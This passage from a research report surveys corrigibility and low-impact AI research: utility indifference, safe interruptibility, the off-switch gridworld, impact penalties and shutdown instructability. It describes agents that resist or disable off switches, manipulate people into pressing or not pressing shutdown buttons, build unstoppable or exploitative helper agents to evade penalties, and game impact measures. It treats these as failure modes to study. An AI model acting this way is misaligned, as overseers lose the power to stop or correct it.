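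This is hard to fix because it follows from the competence clause. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N-maximizer until someone presses the button cannot devote any resources to what happens afterwards. Soares and colleagues noticed the conflict and asked how much an agent should devote to keeping itself and its creations stoppable. Without a limit, an agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They suspected that no simple combination of U_N and U_S would meet all five requirements, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* later proved a related impossibility result.

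### Pressing the button on bad news

Soares and colleagues found that the agent can still have a reason to interfere with the button, even though p cancels. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that just watches expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so N(a), the expected value given that the button is not pressed, rises to 10, and the agent builds the arm.

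The proof is still correct. The agent cannot gain by changing only the probability of a press, but it can gain by changing which outcomes come with a press. In the extreme case, the agent arranges to be shut down after every outcome except the best possible one, and takes wild gambles because the compensation covers every loss. An agent that cannot reach its button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that people press the button then.

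Armstrong's original version was safer in this respect because he recommended tying the explosion to something like a quantum measurement, whose outcome an AI cannot make depend on a coin toss. An AI can much more easily influence people who decide whether to press a button. Soares and colleagues suggested that calculating the expectation differently might help, and a later proposal called causal indifference takes this approach.

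### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) addresses a narrower problem, which is that human interventions can change what a reinforcement learning agent learns to do. Such an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot gets no reward. Trying to fetch a box therefore brings an average reward of 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

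Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, the rule that gives its action for each thing it may observe. When the operator presses the button, then with probability θ the agent follows an interruption policy, such as "stop moving", and otherwise it follows its own policy π. They call π safely interruptible if, whatever the operator's reasons for interrupting and whatever the interruption policy, θ can rise towards 1 over time in such a way that

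V*(t) − V^π(t) → 0 as t grows

Here V^π(t) is the reward that π would collect from step t on if nobody ever interrupted again, and V*(t) is the same for the best possible policy. Both start from the situation that the interrupted agent has actually reached. (A weaker version requires only that the average gap go to zero.)

θ has to start below 1 because an agent that people always stop at the same spot never finds out what lies beyond it. One schedule that works in the proofs is θ = 1 − 1/log t. After a million steps, about one press in fourteen would still have no effect. Other schedules do better, but any button that follows this method must sometimes fail while the agent is learning, which is an awkward property in an emergency stop.

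Q-learning, a standard algorithm that nobody designed for this purpose, meets the definition. It keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) for the value of each action a in each state s. Suppose the agent takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then moves Q(s, a) a little towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where γ discounts later rewards and the maximum runs over every action a′ available in s′. The estimate therefore depends on the best action the agent could take next, even if a person then forces it to take another. As long as the robot sometimes gets to finish outside, it learns what fetching a box is worth, and rainy days do not reduce the estimate.

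A close relative called Sarsa fails because it uses the same rule but takes a′ to be the action that actually comes next, so forced actions count. In Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample, one action always gives a reward of 0.9 and never leads to an interruption. Another gives a reward of 1 but leads to a state where the operator may force an action with reward 0. With γ = 0.5, always taking the safe action is worth 1.8. The other action would be worth 2 without interruptions, but is worth at most 1.75 if interruptions succeed at least half the time, so Sarsa learns to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by calculating the update with the action the agent would have chosen itself.

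They also proved the weaker version of the property for an idealized agent that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment, though no computer could run it. A sufficiently intelligent learner therefore does not necessarily come to resist interruption.

The definition excludes idle agents because it requires π to approach the best possible performance. This competence requirement is exact, like the cryptographers', but it measures only task reward. Suppose that the quickest route to the boxes runs through the cabinet that holds the shutdown button. The best uninterrupted policy drives through the cabinet, and an agent that learns to do the same still counts as safely interruptible. The definition ensures that interruptions do not bias what the agent learns about its task. It assumes that the override works, and does not cover agents that have other reasons to disable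 it, that deceive the operator, or that build machines without shutdown buttons.

In its announcement *New paper* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares worked, nevertheless called the result a new angle of attack on corrigibility. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether every learning algorithm could be adapted, and they left aside scheduled interruptions, for which an agent should prepare. In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) pointed out that work on the subject had assumed that the agent perceives its surroundings perfectly. They showed that an adversary forces a trade-off between the agent's chance of ending up with the best policy and its chance of escaping a danger the adversary has created.

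### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned safe interruptibility into a test. An agent on a small grid earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. The direct route passes through a cell that, half the time, holds the agent in place until the episode ends at 100 steps. A detour crosses a button that disables this mechanism. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour 12, so an uninterrupted run earns 42 points by the direct route and 38 by the detour.

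An agent that maximizes reward should press the button, because the direct route earns 0.5 · 42 − 0.5 · 100 = −29 on average. Leike and colleagues therefore scored safety separately, with a measure that is hidden from the agent and counts only episodes without an interruption. On this measure the direct route scores 42 and the detour to the button scores 38. An agent that wanders without reaching the goal scores far lower than either, so an agent cannot score well by being idle.

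DeepMind trained two agents. A2C, which like Sarsa learns the value of the actions it actually takes, learned to press the button. *Specifying AI safety problems* reports that Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, "correctly" ignored the interruptions and went straight to the goal, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts.

Rainbow's success depended on which action it recorded. When the agent tries to move left in the interruption cell, the mechanism replaces this with a move up, which leaves it where it is. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow recorded "up". If it had recorded "left", it would have learned that moving left from that cell often fails, which would have lowered its estimate of the cell's value and made a detour to the button worthwhile. The same learning rule can therefore pass or fail depending on which move it records, and neither version represents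 the operator or the button's purpose.

Leike and colleagues called their measure an imperfect approximation, which can break if an agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted. Another weakness appeared when Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of the grid without explaining its rules. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41 on the hidden safety measure, about the maximum, while GPT-5-mini scored −18. But Qwen had mistaken the interruption cell for an item to collect. It walked straight in, and when the mechanism stopped it, concluded that the item "must have been picked up". Qwen was a trivial system in the strict sense, because it got a nearly perfect score for not resisting an interruption it had not recognized.

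### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, a revision of a 2019 paper, Holtman (2020) returned to utility indifference and tried to repair it. Holtman simulated an agent that runs a car factory and can foresee every consequence of its actions. At each step it can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 points each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. After six steps, people decide that petrol cars were a mistake and press a button that makes each new petrol car worth −2 points. The agent can also build one fewer car and use the effort to lobby people to press the button later.

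Without a correction, it lobbies. Holtman then added a compensating term at the moment of the press:

f = V(R_N) − V(R_S)

R_N and R_S are the rewards before and after the press, and each V is the total that an agent with that reward could expect from then on. The agent stopped lobbying, but because it was only indifferent, it was still willing to disable the button if doing so raised car production by 1% for one step. Holtman's answer is to make the button physically hard to reach, which matches Armstrong's assumption that leaving the explosives alone is easier than tampering with them.

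The corrected agent also neglected its equipment, much like the agent with the shutdown circuit. In one simulation, a physical process would destroy its ability to build electric cars at step 10. The agent could have prevented this at step 3 by giving up one petrol car, but it did not. After the button press, it built electric cars until the equipment failed, and then built nothing. In another simulation, it halted production just before the button press to improve a petrol car production line that it would never use again.

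Holtman corrected the neglect by adding a second term, which imposed a penalty of 10,000 whenever an agent with reward R_S could no longer earn at least 5 points. The agent then spent resources on the protection. Holtman also added a sixth requirement to the 2015 list, that U must give an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators needed for a minimally successful shutdown. This restores part of the duty to repair from the informal list by Soares and colleagues. The 5-point figure finally provides a threshold, though only for this factory.

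The threshold detects only what R_S measures. Suppose that the agent builds a subagent that makes petrol engines and cannot be stopped. R_S counts only finished cars, so neither term discourages making the engines. Holtman expects that an advanced agent will want to keep control of its subagents anyway. That may well be true, but the successor requirement then rests partly on an assumption about agents in general.

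Holtman's proof of corrigibility also assumes, among other things, that the rest of the world does not react to which reward function the agent's computer contains. The proof needs this assumption because f compares the real agent, which contains the combined reward R, with two imaginary agents that contain only R_N or R_S.

Without this assumption, the agent can gain by sabotaging a version of itself that exists only in the formula and then getting people to press the button. Suppose ten steps remain and ignore discounting. The R_N agent would earn 200 from petrol cars and the R_S agent 100 from electric ones. After a press, the real agent earns 100 from electric cars plus a compensation of 200 − 100, for a total of 200, the same as it would have earned without a press. Now suppose the agent first builds a device that inspects its computer and halves the factory's output if it finds R_S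 there. The device never goes off, because the computer contains R. But the imaginary R_S agent would set it off and earn only 50, which at 5 points per step is still enough to avoid the penalty. The compensation therefore rises to 150 and the real agent's total to 250, which is 50 more than it would earn without a press.

A LessWrong page also titled *Utility indifference* warns against such constructions with the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". Here the minus sign in front of V(R_S) rewards the agent for making shutdown look worse than it is.

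Holtman thinks engineers could make the assumption close enough to true for practical purposes, and also gives a more complicated compensating term whose proof does not need the assumption. A later paper by Holtman describes an agent that provably meets all six requirements but is still less corrigible than people would ideally like.

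## Definitions of low impact, 2012 to 2021

A corrigible agent lets people fix a mistake in its goals, but the correction may come after the agent has caused irreversible harm. Research on low impact therefore aims for an agent that does its task and changes little else, so that even a badly chosen goal does limited harm.

Armstrong raised the problem of defining low impact in a 2012 post titled *the mathematics of reduced impact help needed*. Someone who plays chess against Deep Blue cannot predict its moves but can predict that they will lose. Similarly, people could not predict how an out-of-control AI that maximizes paperclips would reach its goal, but they could predict a universe full of paperclips. Researchers hoped that "changes little" would be easier to define than "does no harm", since it might not require a list of everything people value. The Alignment Forum's page on *low impact*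 describes this hope and reports that others rejected most of Armstrong's preliminary suggestions.

### Billions of small facts

To penalize change, one needs a number for it. At the level of atoms every action changes everything, so Armstrong and Levinstein proposed describing the world with billions of coarser facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Write V for a complete list of values for these facts, X for the event that the AI gets switched on, and ¬X for the event that it doesn't. One of their impact measures is

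R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where the maximum runs over all possible lists V. They use probabilities because some processes are chaotic. If an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then swings a close election, its impact still counts as low, because nobody could have predicted the effect.

The idle AI scores about 0, but so do some very destructive systems. Suppose the world would end up in one of a million equally likely conditions without the AI, but the AI takes over and moves it to one of a million entirely different conditions, chosen at random. Each condition's probability changes by only one in a million, so R is 0.000001. Adding up the changes instead of taking the largest would give 2, the highest possible total. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum could work.

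They also looked for ways to get large benefits from low-impact systems. In one example, a laser needs an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. Two AIs each supply one coordinate, and each must have a low impact if the other is assumed to be off. Under that assumption the laser will miss, so supplying the right coordinate changes nothing important, and both AIs do it. Armstrong's post *high impact from low impact* points out that the requirement doesn't cover what happens when both AIs are on, as they always are in this arrangement. One AI could therefore build another agent that behaves well if the second AI is off and acts without restraint if it is on.

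### The weight of the penalty

In Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, U = u − μR, the task reward u has an upper limit, so that the agent cannot justify an enormous impact with an enormous gain. What the agent does then depends on μ. Consider three plans:

| | u | R |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Sensible plan | 0.9 | 1 |
| Catastrophe | 1 | 1.5 |

If μ is above 0.9, the agent does nothing. Between 0.2 and 0.9 it chooses the sensible plan, and below 0.2 it chooses the catastrophe. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer who starts with a high μ and reduces it until the agent does something useful can take the agent straight from doing nothing to catastrophe. That happens here if the designer starts at 1 and divides by ten, because the next value is 0.1.

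There may also be no safe value of μ. If the catastrophe had an R of 1.05 instead of 1.5, the agent would do nothing at high values of μ and choose the catastrophe at all others. Armstrong and Levinstein think something like this could happen in practice, because just the news that an AI had done something might affect economic policy and the future of AI research. Any useful action would then have a large impact. Tuning μ cannot help if the measure gives sensible plans and catastrophes similar scores, so later researchers worked on the measure.

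### What to compare the world with

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) separated the choice of an impact measure's baseline from the choice of how to measure distance from it. They showed that several bad behaviours come from the baseline alone.

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. This works if only the agent changes the world, but otherwise the agent has a reason to stop people from changing things. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' small grid worlds, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The customer eating the sushi would be an irreversible change, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. The researchers call this interference.

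Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, a world in which the agent never acted, avoids the problem because the customer eats the sushi in that world too. But it causes a new problem, called offsetting. Suppose a vase is on the belt and will break at the end, and the agent gets 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized, say 1 point, for each step the vase stays intact. If 17 steps remain, an agent that saves the vase and stops ends with 33 points, while one that collects the reward and puts the vase back two steps later ends with 48.

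*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes the next fix, the stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues first proposed in 2019. It compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized once, when it saves the vase. After that, the baseline includes the intact vase, so the agent no longer has a reason to put it back.

But looking only one step ahead misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The usual solution is to simulate both options for some time, with the agent doing nothing after the first step. One drawback, noted by Lindner and colleagues, is that an agent planning to jump cannot include its landing in such a simulation.

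The stepwise baseline also removes desirable incentives for an agent to undo its side effects. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The baseline penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Lindner and colleagues want a baseline under which the agent closes the door but does not put the saved vase back on the conveyor belt. They consider this an unsolved problem, because it requires distinguishing the purpose of a task from the means to it, and comparing states doesn't provide that information.

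Doing nothing may also be disastrous, as with the car on the highway mentioned earlier. Krakovna and colleagues add that the agent can then do lesser damage without penalty. If the car would crash whenever the agent stopped steering, the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in it.

### How to measure the difference

An obvious measure of distance is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. Let reach(x, y) be the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from state x to state y. When γ = 1, this is the probability of ever reaching y. The "unreachability" measure is 1 − reach(s, s′), where s is the actual state and s′ the baseline. One irreversible act already brings it to its maximum of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more with no further penalty.

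Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(reach(s′, z) − reach(s, z), 0)

The sum is over all states z, and |S| is the number of states. Suppose a room contains three vases, nothing else in it can change, and γ = 1. Each vase is either intact or broken, so there are eight states. Breaking one vase makes four states unreachable, which gives a penalty of 4/8 = 0.5, and breaking all three gives a penalty of 7/8 = 0.875. The penalty increases with the amount of damage, but not in proportion to it. With ten vases, breaking the first still adds 0.5 to the penalty, while breaking the last adds about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, perhaps based on human feedback.

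Their experiments used scores on which 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. These are the results for relative reachability with γ = 0.99:

| | No penalty | Starting state | Never acted | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sushi alone | 0.8 | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Save the vase and stop | 0.98 | high | 0 | high |
| Keep a box out of a corner | 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

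In the sushi and vase worlds, the agent behaves well without any penalty but misbehaves under a penalty with the wrong baseline. Only the stepwise baseline does well in all three worlds. However, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, and a designer who could calculate that score would have little need for an impact measure.

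An agent penalized by the unreachability measure with the starting state as the baseline also left the sushi alone, but it passed the test trivially. The belt moves whatever the agent does, so the starting state is always out of reach and the penalty is always 1. Because the penalty is constant, it doesn't affect the agent's choices.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner's measure replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the agent pays for changing how well it could pursue them. Write Q_i(s, a) for the total discounted reward of type i that the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then did its best to maximize that reward. Write ∅ for doing nothing. The agent maximizes

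R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

where R is the reward for the task. This is called attainable utility preservation. The auxiliary goals can be random. Breaking a factory's equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, and one of these is probably the goal that the designers should have written down. An agent that keeps its options open for random goals therefore tends to keep them open for the right one, and the designers can correct its instructions later.

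In Turner's grid worlds the penalty has an upper limit. Reaching the target earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal. The fraction is then 1, so the agent's total is 1 − λ. The agent finishes its task with Turner's usual λ of 0.67 but never does with a λ above 1.

Turner was more optimistic than Armstrong and Levinstein about choosing a weight. Posting as TurnTrout, he argued that four numbers are enough to set the impact level so that the agent's first plan is reasonable and not catastrophic. An accompanying criterion compares the impact of the first catastrophe the agent might choose with that of its first reasonable plan. The argument therefore needs a measure under which the catastrophe has much more impact than the reasonable plan.

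Unlike relative reachability, Turner's measure penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch. Staying on increases its ability to pursue nearly every goal, so a penalty on losses alone gives it no reason to leave the switch intact. Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures with the never-acted baseline and found that agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for all changes did not. They note that penalizing gains can also prevent the agent from making desirable changes.

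The off switch also shows why Turner needed simulations. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. If the agent disables the switch now, its total discounted reward can be 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, for a total of 249. The difference is only 1, even though continued inaction leads to shutdown and disabling the switch prevents it. Turner therefore compares the options after several simulated steps of inaction, when it is too late to disable the switch.

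Turner tested the method in five grid worlds, where the agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone. The full version, with 30 random auxiliary goals, avoided all five side effects. A version that measured impact against the starting state blocked the pallet and disabled the switch. Another, which measured it against what would have happened if the agent had never acted, put the vase back. A version that penalized only losses disabled the switch. In the crate world, five random goals were enough. These are good results, but each world had only one possible side effect, and the agent could not build anything.

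### The helper

Attainable utility preservation measures what one particular agent could achieve. Armstrong showed that an agent able to build other agents can exploit this to keep its penalty at zero. Naiff and Goel (2023) summarize the argument in *Low-impact agency* and call such measures "indexical" because the measures refer to the agent itself.

Suppose the auxiliary goals are carrying crates and painting fences. For each goal, the table gives the number of crates the agent could carry or fences it could paint if it worked only on that goal from the next step on. The penalty is the total change in these numbers compared with doing nothing.

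| What the agent does now | Crates | Fences | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Builds a strong helper that obeys it | 110 | 44 | 140 |
| Builds a strong helper that ignores it | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Builds a strong helper with a special rule | 10 | 4 | 0 |

The obedient helper incurs a penalty because anything it would do on command counts as the agent's own ability. The helper that ignores the agent still has side effects. It has cleared an aisle, which makes carrying easier, and used up some paint.

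The special rule cancels these effects. If the agent starts carrying crates, the helper gets in its way until it has lost two, and if the agent starts painting, the helper paints one fence for it. Otherwise, the helper pursues the main task by any means available. Every measured ability is then exactly at its baseline, so the agent receives no penalty for building the helper. The agent never carries crates or paints fences, so the helper never has to follow the rule.

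From then on the agent does nothing. The stepwise baseline compares each of its actions with doing nothing, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the helper does. The agent on the building site left out shutdown commands only to save effort, but this agent has a positive reason to build a machine it doesn't control.

Other versions of the measure restrict the helper more. With the never-acted baseline, the helper must keep the agent's abilities at their original level throughout. It can do this by weakening the agent as the helper's own work makes the auxiliary goals easier. Naiff and Goel report that this does not avoid a penalty on lost abilities, because weakening the agent would trigger the penalty. But such a penalty doesn't limit power, and a sufficiently powerful agent can do great damage while remaining able to achieve all its auxiliary goals.

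Armstrong and Levinstein's definition does not have this gap, because the billions of facts it uses describe the world and not the agent. If a stock exchange closes, that counts as a change no matter who closed it.

To build the helper, the agent must work out the rule before it builds anything powerful, and it must avoid penalties at every step. With hundreds of auxiliary goals, this would take great skill, but highly skilled agents are the ones that most need restraining. Naiff and Goel also point out that an agent might simply persuade a human to act for it.

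### SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) tested a simple penalty in much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell of a grid lives or dies at every step depending on how many living neighbours it has. A single disturbance can spread a long way. In one task, the agent had to remove red cells from a grid that also contained fragile green patterns and yellow patterns that kept changing at random.

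During training, the agent received a penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. Wainwright and Eckersley measured the damage separately, by comparing the grid with how it would have developed without the agent.

| λ | Task completed | Damage to green | Damage to yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
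| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Randomness alone produces a yellow score of about 0.1, so the agent without a penalty hardly affected the yellow patterns. With a penalty of 0.5, the agent destroyed new yellow cells as they appeared, to bring the grid closer to its starting state. This is the same interference as in the sushi example, but learned in a complex world. At 1.5, the agent did almost nothing, so it caused almost no damage. None of the four weights produced an agent that was both useful and safe.

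The results were even worse when the agent only had to find the exit. Without a penalty, the agent succeeded 64% of the time. A λ of 0.1 reduced this to 6.7%, and a λ of 0.2 reduced it to 3.4%. Damage to green patterns rose from 0.62 without a penalty to 0.65 at a λ of 0.1 and 0.75 at a λ of 0.2.

Wainwright and Eckersley had expected trouble in changing environments, and chose the starting state partly because the agent could calculate it without a simulator. Their penalty did help in grids without random patterns. In the red-cell task, for example, a λ of 1 reduced damage from 0.27 to 0.19, while the share of the task completed fell only from 0.76 to 0.70.

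Turner later tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from random exploration. In a building task with random yellow patterns, the agent earned 111% of the reward of an agent without a penalty and caused 39% of the side effects. When it had to remove red cells from a grid without random patterns, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects, and the simple penalty did much better. With a large enough penalty weight λ, the agent stopped moving. Turner counted only damage to green cells, so we can't tell from these results whether the agent also destroyed yellow ones.

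### Harm and benefit

Even with a perfect baseline, a measure based only on the size of a change penalizes good and bad changes alike. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces 10 tonnes of toxic waste a day, while another makes the same amount of product and releases 30 tonnes of oxygen. The AI would choose the toxic reaction because it releases less mass. Increasing the weight of the penalty could only make the AI shut the plant down, and reducing it would not change which reaction has the smaller penalty. If the AI found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage that too.

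Attainable utility preservation can in principle distinguish harm from benefit if designers choose auxiliary rewards that reflect what they care about. But Lindner and colleagues point out that this requires designers to specify their values, which impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary. Krakovna and colleagues' idea of weighting states also requires this.

Naiff and Goel illustrate the point with an example from Armstrong. Suppose an AI's actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would displace far less mass, but people consider it the larger impact because of what they value.

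This may still be easier for designers than specifying all human values. Naiff and Goel argue that people who disagree about whether an invasion is good can agree that it is a major event. Designers can also be cautious and count an act as high-impact if anyone would. This would make the agent less useful, but designers would not have to settle what is good. The argument is plausible, but accepting it means giving up the original hope of defining low impact without relying on values.

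### One safeguard among several

The researchers who proposed these measures did not claim that the measures were sufficient. Krakovna and colleagues say their approach is not a complete solution and suggest combining a penalty with human oversight. They describe avoiding the bad behaviours in their tests as "a bare minimum". Turner asks what can be done "absent a full solution" to alignment, and says his thesis does not offer a reliable way to prevent AI systems from seeking power.

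This is a fair reply to the helper, because a safeguard that a very capable agent can get around is still worth having, especially alongside other safeguards. It is a weaker reply to interference and offsetting, where the impact measure itself causes the damage. The SafeLife agent disturbed the yellow patterns only after Wainwright and Eckersley added a penalty. Human overseers might notice such behaviour, but they would then be guarding against harm caused by the impact measure.

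Naiff and Goel add a problem that does not show up in the grid worlds. A real agent has to estimate its impact with its own model of the world, so it could reduce its penalty by changing the model. They found little research on this problem.

Later work reuses parts of the older measures. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes attainable utility preservation as one part of a larger design, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses the same penalty to encourage cautious, reversible behaviour. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalizes only changes for the worse.

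Other researchers penalize harm directly. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the value of an action a is

Y(a) − β · HR(a, a′)

where Y is the outcome, HR is the rate at which a causes harm compared with a reference action a′, and β sets the weight. In medicine, for instance, surgery may leave some early-stage patients worse off than a less invasive treatment would. Someone has to decide what counts as harm, so values enter openly. The idle system has a counterpart here as well, since a policy that always chooses the reference action has a harm rate of zero, and only Y gives it a reason to do anything else.

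*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticizes attainable utility preservation for protecting the agent's own options rather than those of the people it affects. Its alternative first limits harm to those people, then lets the agent pursue its own objective within that limit. No reward, however large, can then justify harm beyond the limit, but an agent that does nothing still satisfies it wherever inaction is harmless.

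*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) restricts the agent's capability instead of its impact. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes an imperfect reward will cause a catastrophe unless the designers can specify an astronomical amount of detail about what they want. If the agent's capability is suitably limited, the same reward can still lead to better results than acting without it. As with μ, the designers have to find a range of capability between useless and dangerous.

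## Shutdown defined in causal models, 2020 to 2023

Soares and colleagues modelled the shutdown problem with two utility functions for the agent and none for the people who can press the shutdown button. In 2023 Carey and Everitt added a utility function for those people. This let them define good behaviour around a shutdown request partly by how it affects the person making the request, and prove that an agent behaving this way does not harm that person on average.

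### A chatbot and its user

The running example is a future chatbot trained to maximize the time a user spends talking to it. Some users value the conversation, but others would be better off without it. The chatbot can influence whether the user asks it to stop by steering the conversation. It can also ignore the request, for instance by opening a new chat window.

Carey and Everitt draw such situations as causal influence diagrams. These are graphs of chance events, decisions and utilities, with arrows for what affects what. Every shutdown problem in their sense contains the chain

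D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

possibly with other events in between. D₁ is what the agent does before the user decides, H is the user's request, D₂ is the agent's response, S is whether the agent actually stops, and U is the user's utility. H = 0 means that the user requests shutdown, and S = 0 means that the agent and all its subagents have shut down. D₂ and S are separate because an agent that has already built an unstoppable subagent can choose to shut down and still fail to.

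In the model, observing an event also differs from causing it. The expression do(H = 0) denotes an intervention that sets the request to "shut down", whatever the user would have chosen, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

Suppose that a conversation is worth 1 to half the users and −1 to the other half, and that stopping is worth 0. A chatbot that never manipulates anyone and always obeys is then worth 1/2 on average, because the first group keeps talking and the second group turns it off. Carey and Everitt give the same figure for this policy.

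### Obedience, vigilance and caution

They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions. In these conditions, i is the information the user has when deciding, and U_off is the utility the user would get if the agent shut down at that point.

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the user requests shutdown, the agent is certain to shut down.
- Vigilance: if E[U | i] < E[U_off | i], then H = 0. The user requests shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse on average, given what the user knows. The agent has to ensure this with certainty.
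- Caution: E[U_off] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the agent down leaves the user at a neutral level of utility or better.

Obedience requires an agent to shut down whenever it is asked to, and an agent can't satisfy this condition by preventing the request. A chatbot that charms every user into staying, and would ignore a shutdown request if one came, fails because obedience is evaluated under the intervention do(H = 0), in which the user makes the request. The chatbot would pass a weaker condition that Carey and Everitt also define, obedience "on distribution", which covers only requests that really occur.

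The vigilance condition addresses the charm. The expected values in the formula depend on what the agent will actually do, so a user who willingly continues a harmful conversation is not vigilant if the available information, read correctly, points to harm. The machine with its button locked in a vault also fails the definition. If H represents pressing the button, people don't press it when they should, and if H represents wanting to press it, the machine disobeys.

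Caution excludes an agent that makes itself indispensable. Suppose the chatbot takes control of a family's medical records, bank account and front door, and then starts to charge for access. Letting it continue is worth −5 to the family and shutting it down is worth −10. A vigilant family leaves it on, and the chatbot would obey if they told it to shut down, so it meets the first two conditions while making them worse off. It fails caution because the value of shutting it down, −10, is below 0.

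A short proof shows that these conditions protect the user. Where continuing would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant user requests shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the user gets U_off. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as shutting down, so the user gets at least U_off. The average of U is therefore at least the average of U_off, and caution requires that average to be at least 0.

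Requiring caution can also exclude agents that have done nothing wrong. Carey and Everitt mention a system in charge of an electricity network, where simply switching the system off may be dangerous. If the danger comes from the network, the system may have no cautious policy. Carey and Everitt would like "shutdown" to mean that an agent stops influencing the world and responsibly hands back control, but they leave the definition open.

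### The agent that always shuts down

The following case is this report's own derivation from the three formulas. An agent that shuts down regardless of what anyone wants always has S = 0.

A chatbot that closes itself as soon as it starts is shutdown instructable if shutting down is harmless. It is obedient because it shuts down after every request. Vigilance holds vacuously, even if the user is asleep, because U and U_off are always equal. E[U | i] is therefore never below E[U_off | i], so the user never needs to request shutdown. Caution holds because shutting down is harmless.

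Caution does exclude some agents of this kind. An agent that deletes the user's files and then shuts down passes the first two conditions. It fails the third because U_off includes the loss of the files, unless the agent also did enough good to make up for that loss.

This would probably not surprise Carey and Everitt. They remark that a cautious agent that always shuts down must be beneficial, which in their terms means only that the average of U is at least 0. They also let agents be "over-cautious" and shut down more often than necessary. They rule out indiscriminate shutdown only as a condition of their Theorem 10, which is about a related definition.

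The user can also trivialize the definition. Carey and Everitt point out that a user who always requests shutdown counts as vigilant, because the condition allows unnecessary requests. Any obedient agent with such a user is always off. An agent could bring this about by frightening the user, provided it does enough good to offset the fright. Thorstad also lets agents encourage shutdown, but on the narrower ground that this may be desirable when their actions would lead to catastrophe.

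A required level of usefulness would have to be a fourth condition, on U itself, rather than a shift in the utility function. Carey and Everitt note that one can shift any utility function so that 0 stands for whatever level people require. Suppose people require the chatbot to be worth at least 1/4, and subtract 1/4 from every outcome. The always-off chatbot now scores −1/4 and fails caution. But the chatbot that never manipulates and always obeys also fails, even though its own average is 1/4, because caution applies to the value of shutdown, and shutting it down is also worth −1/4.

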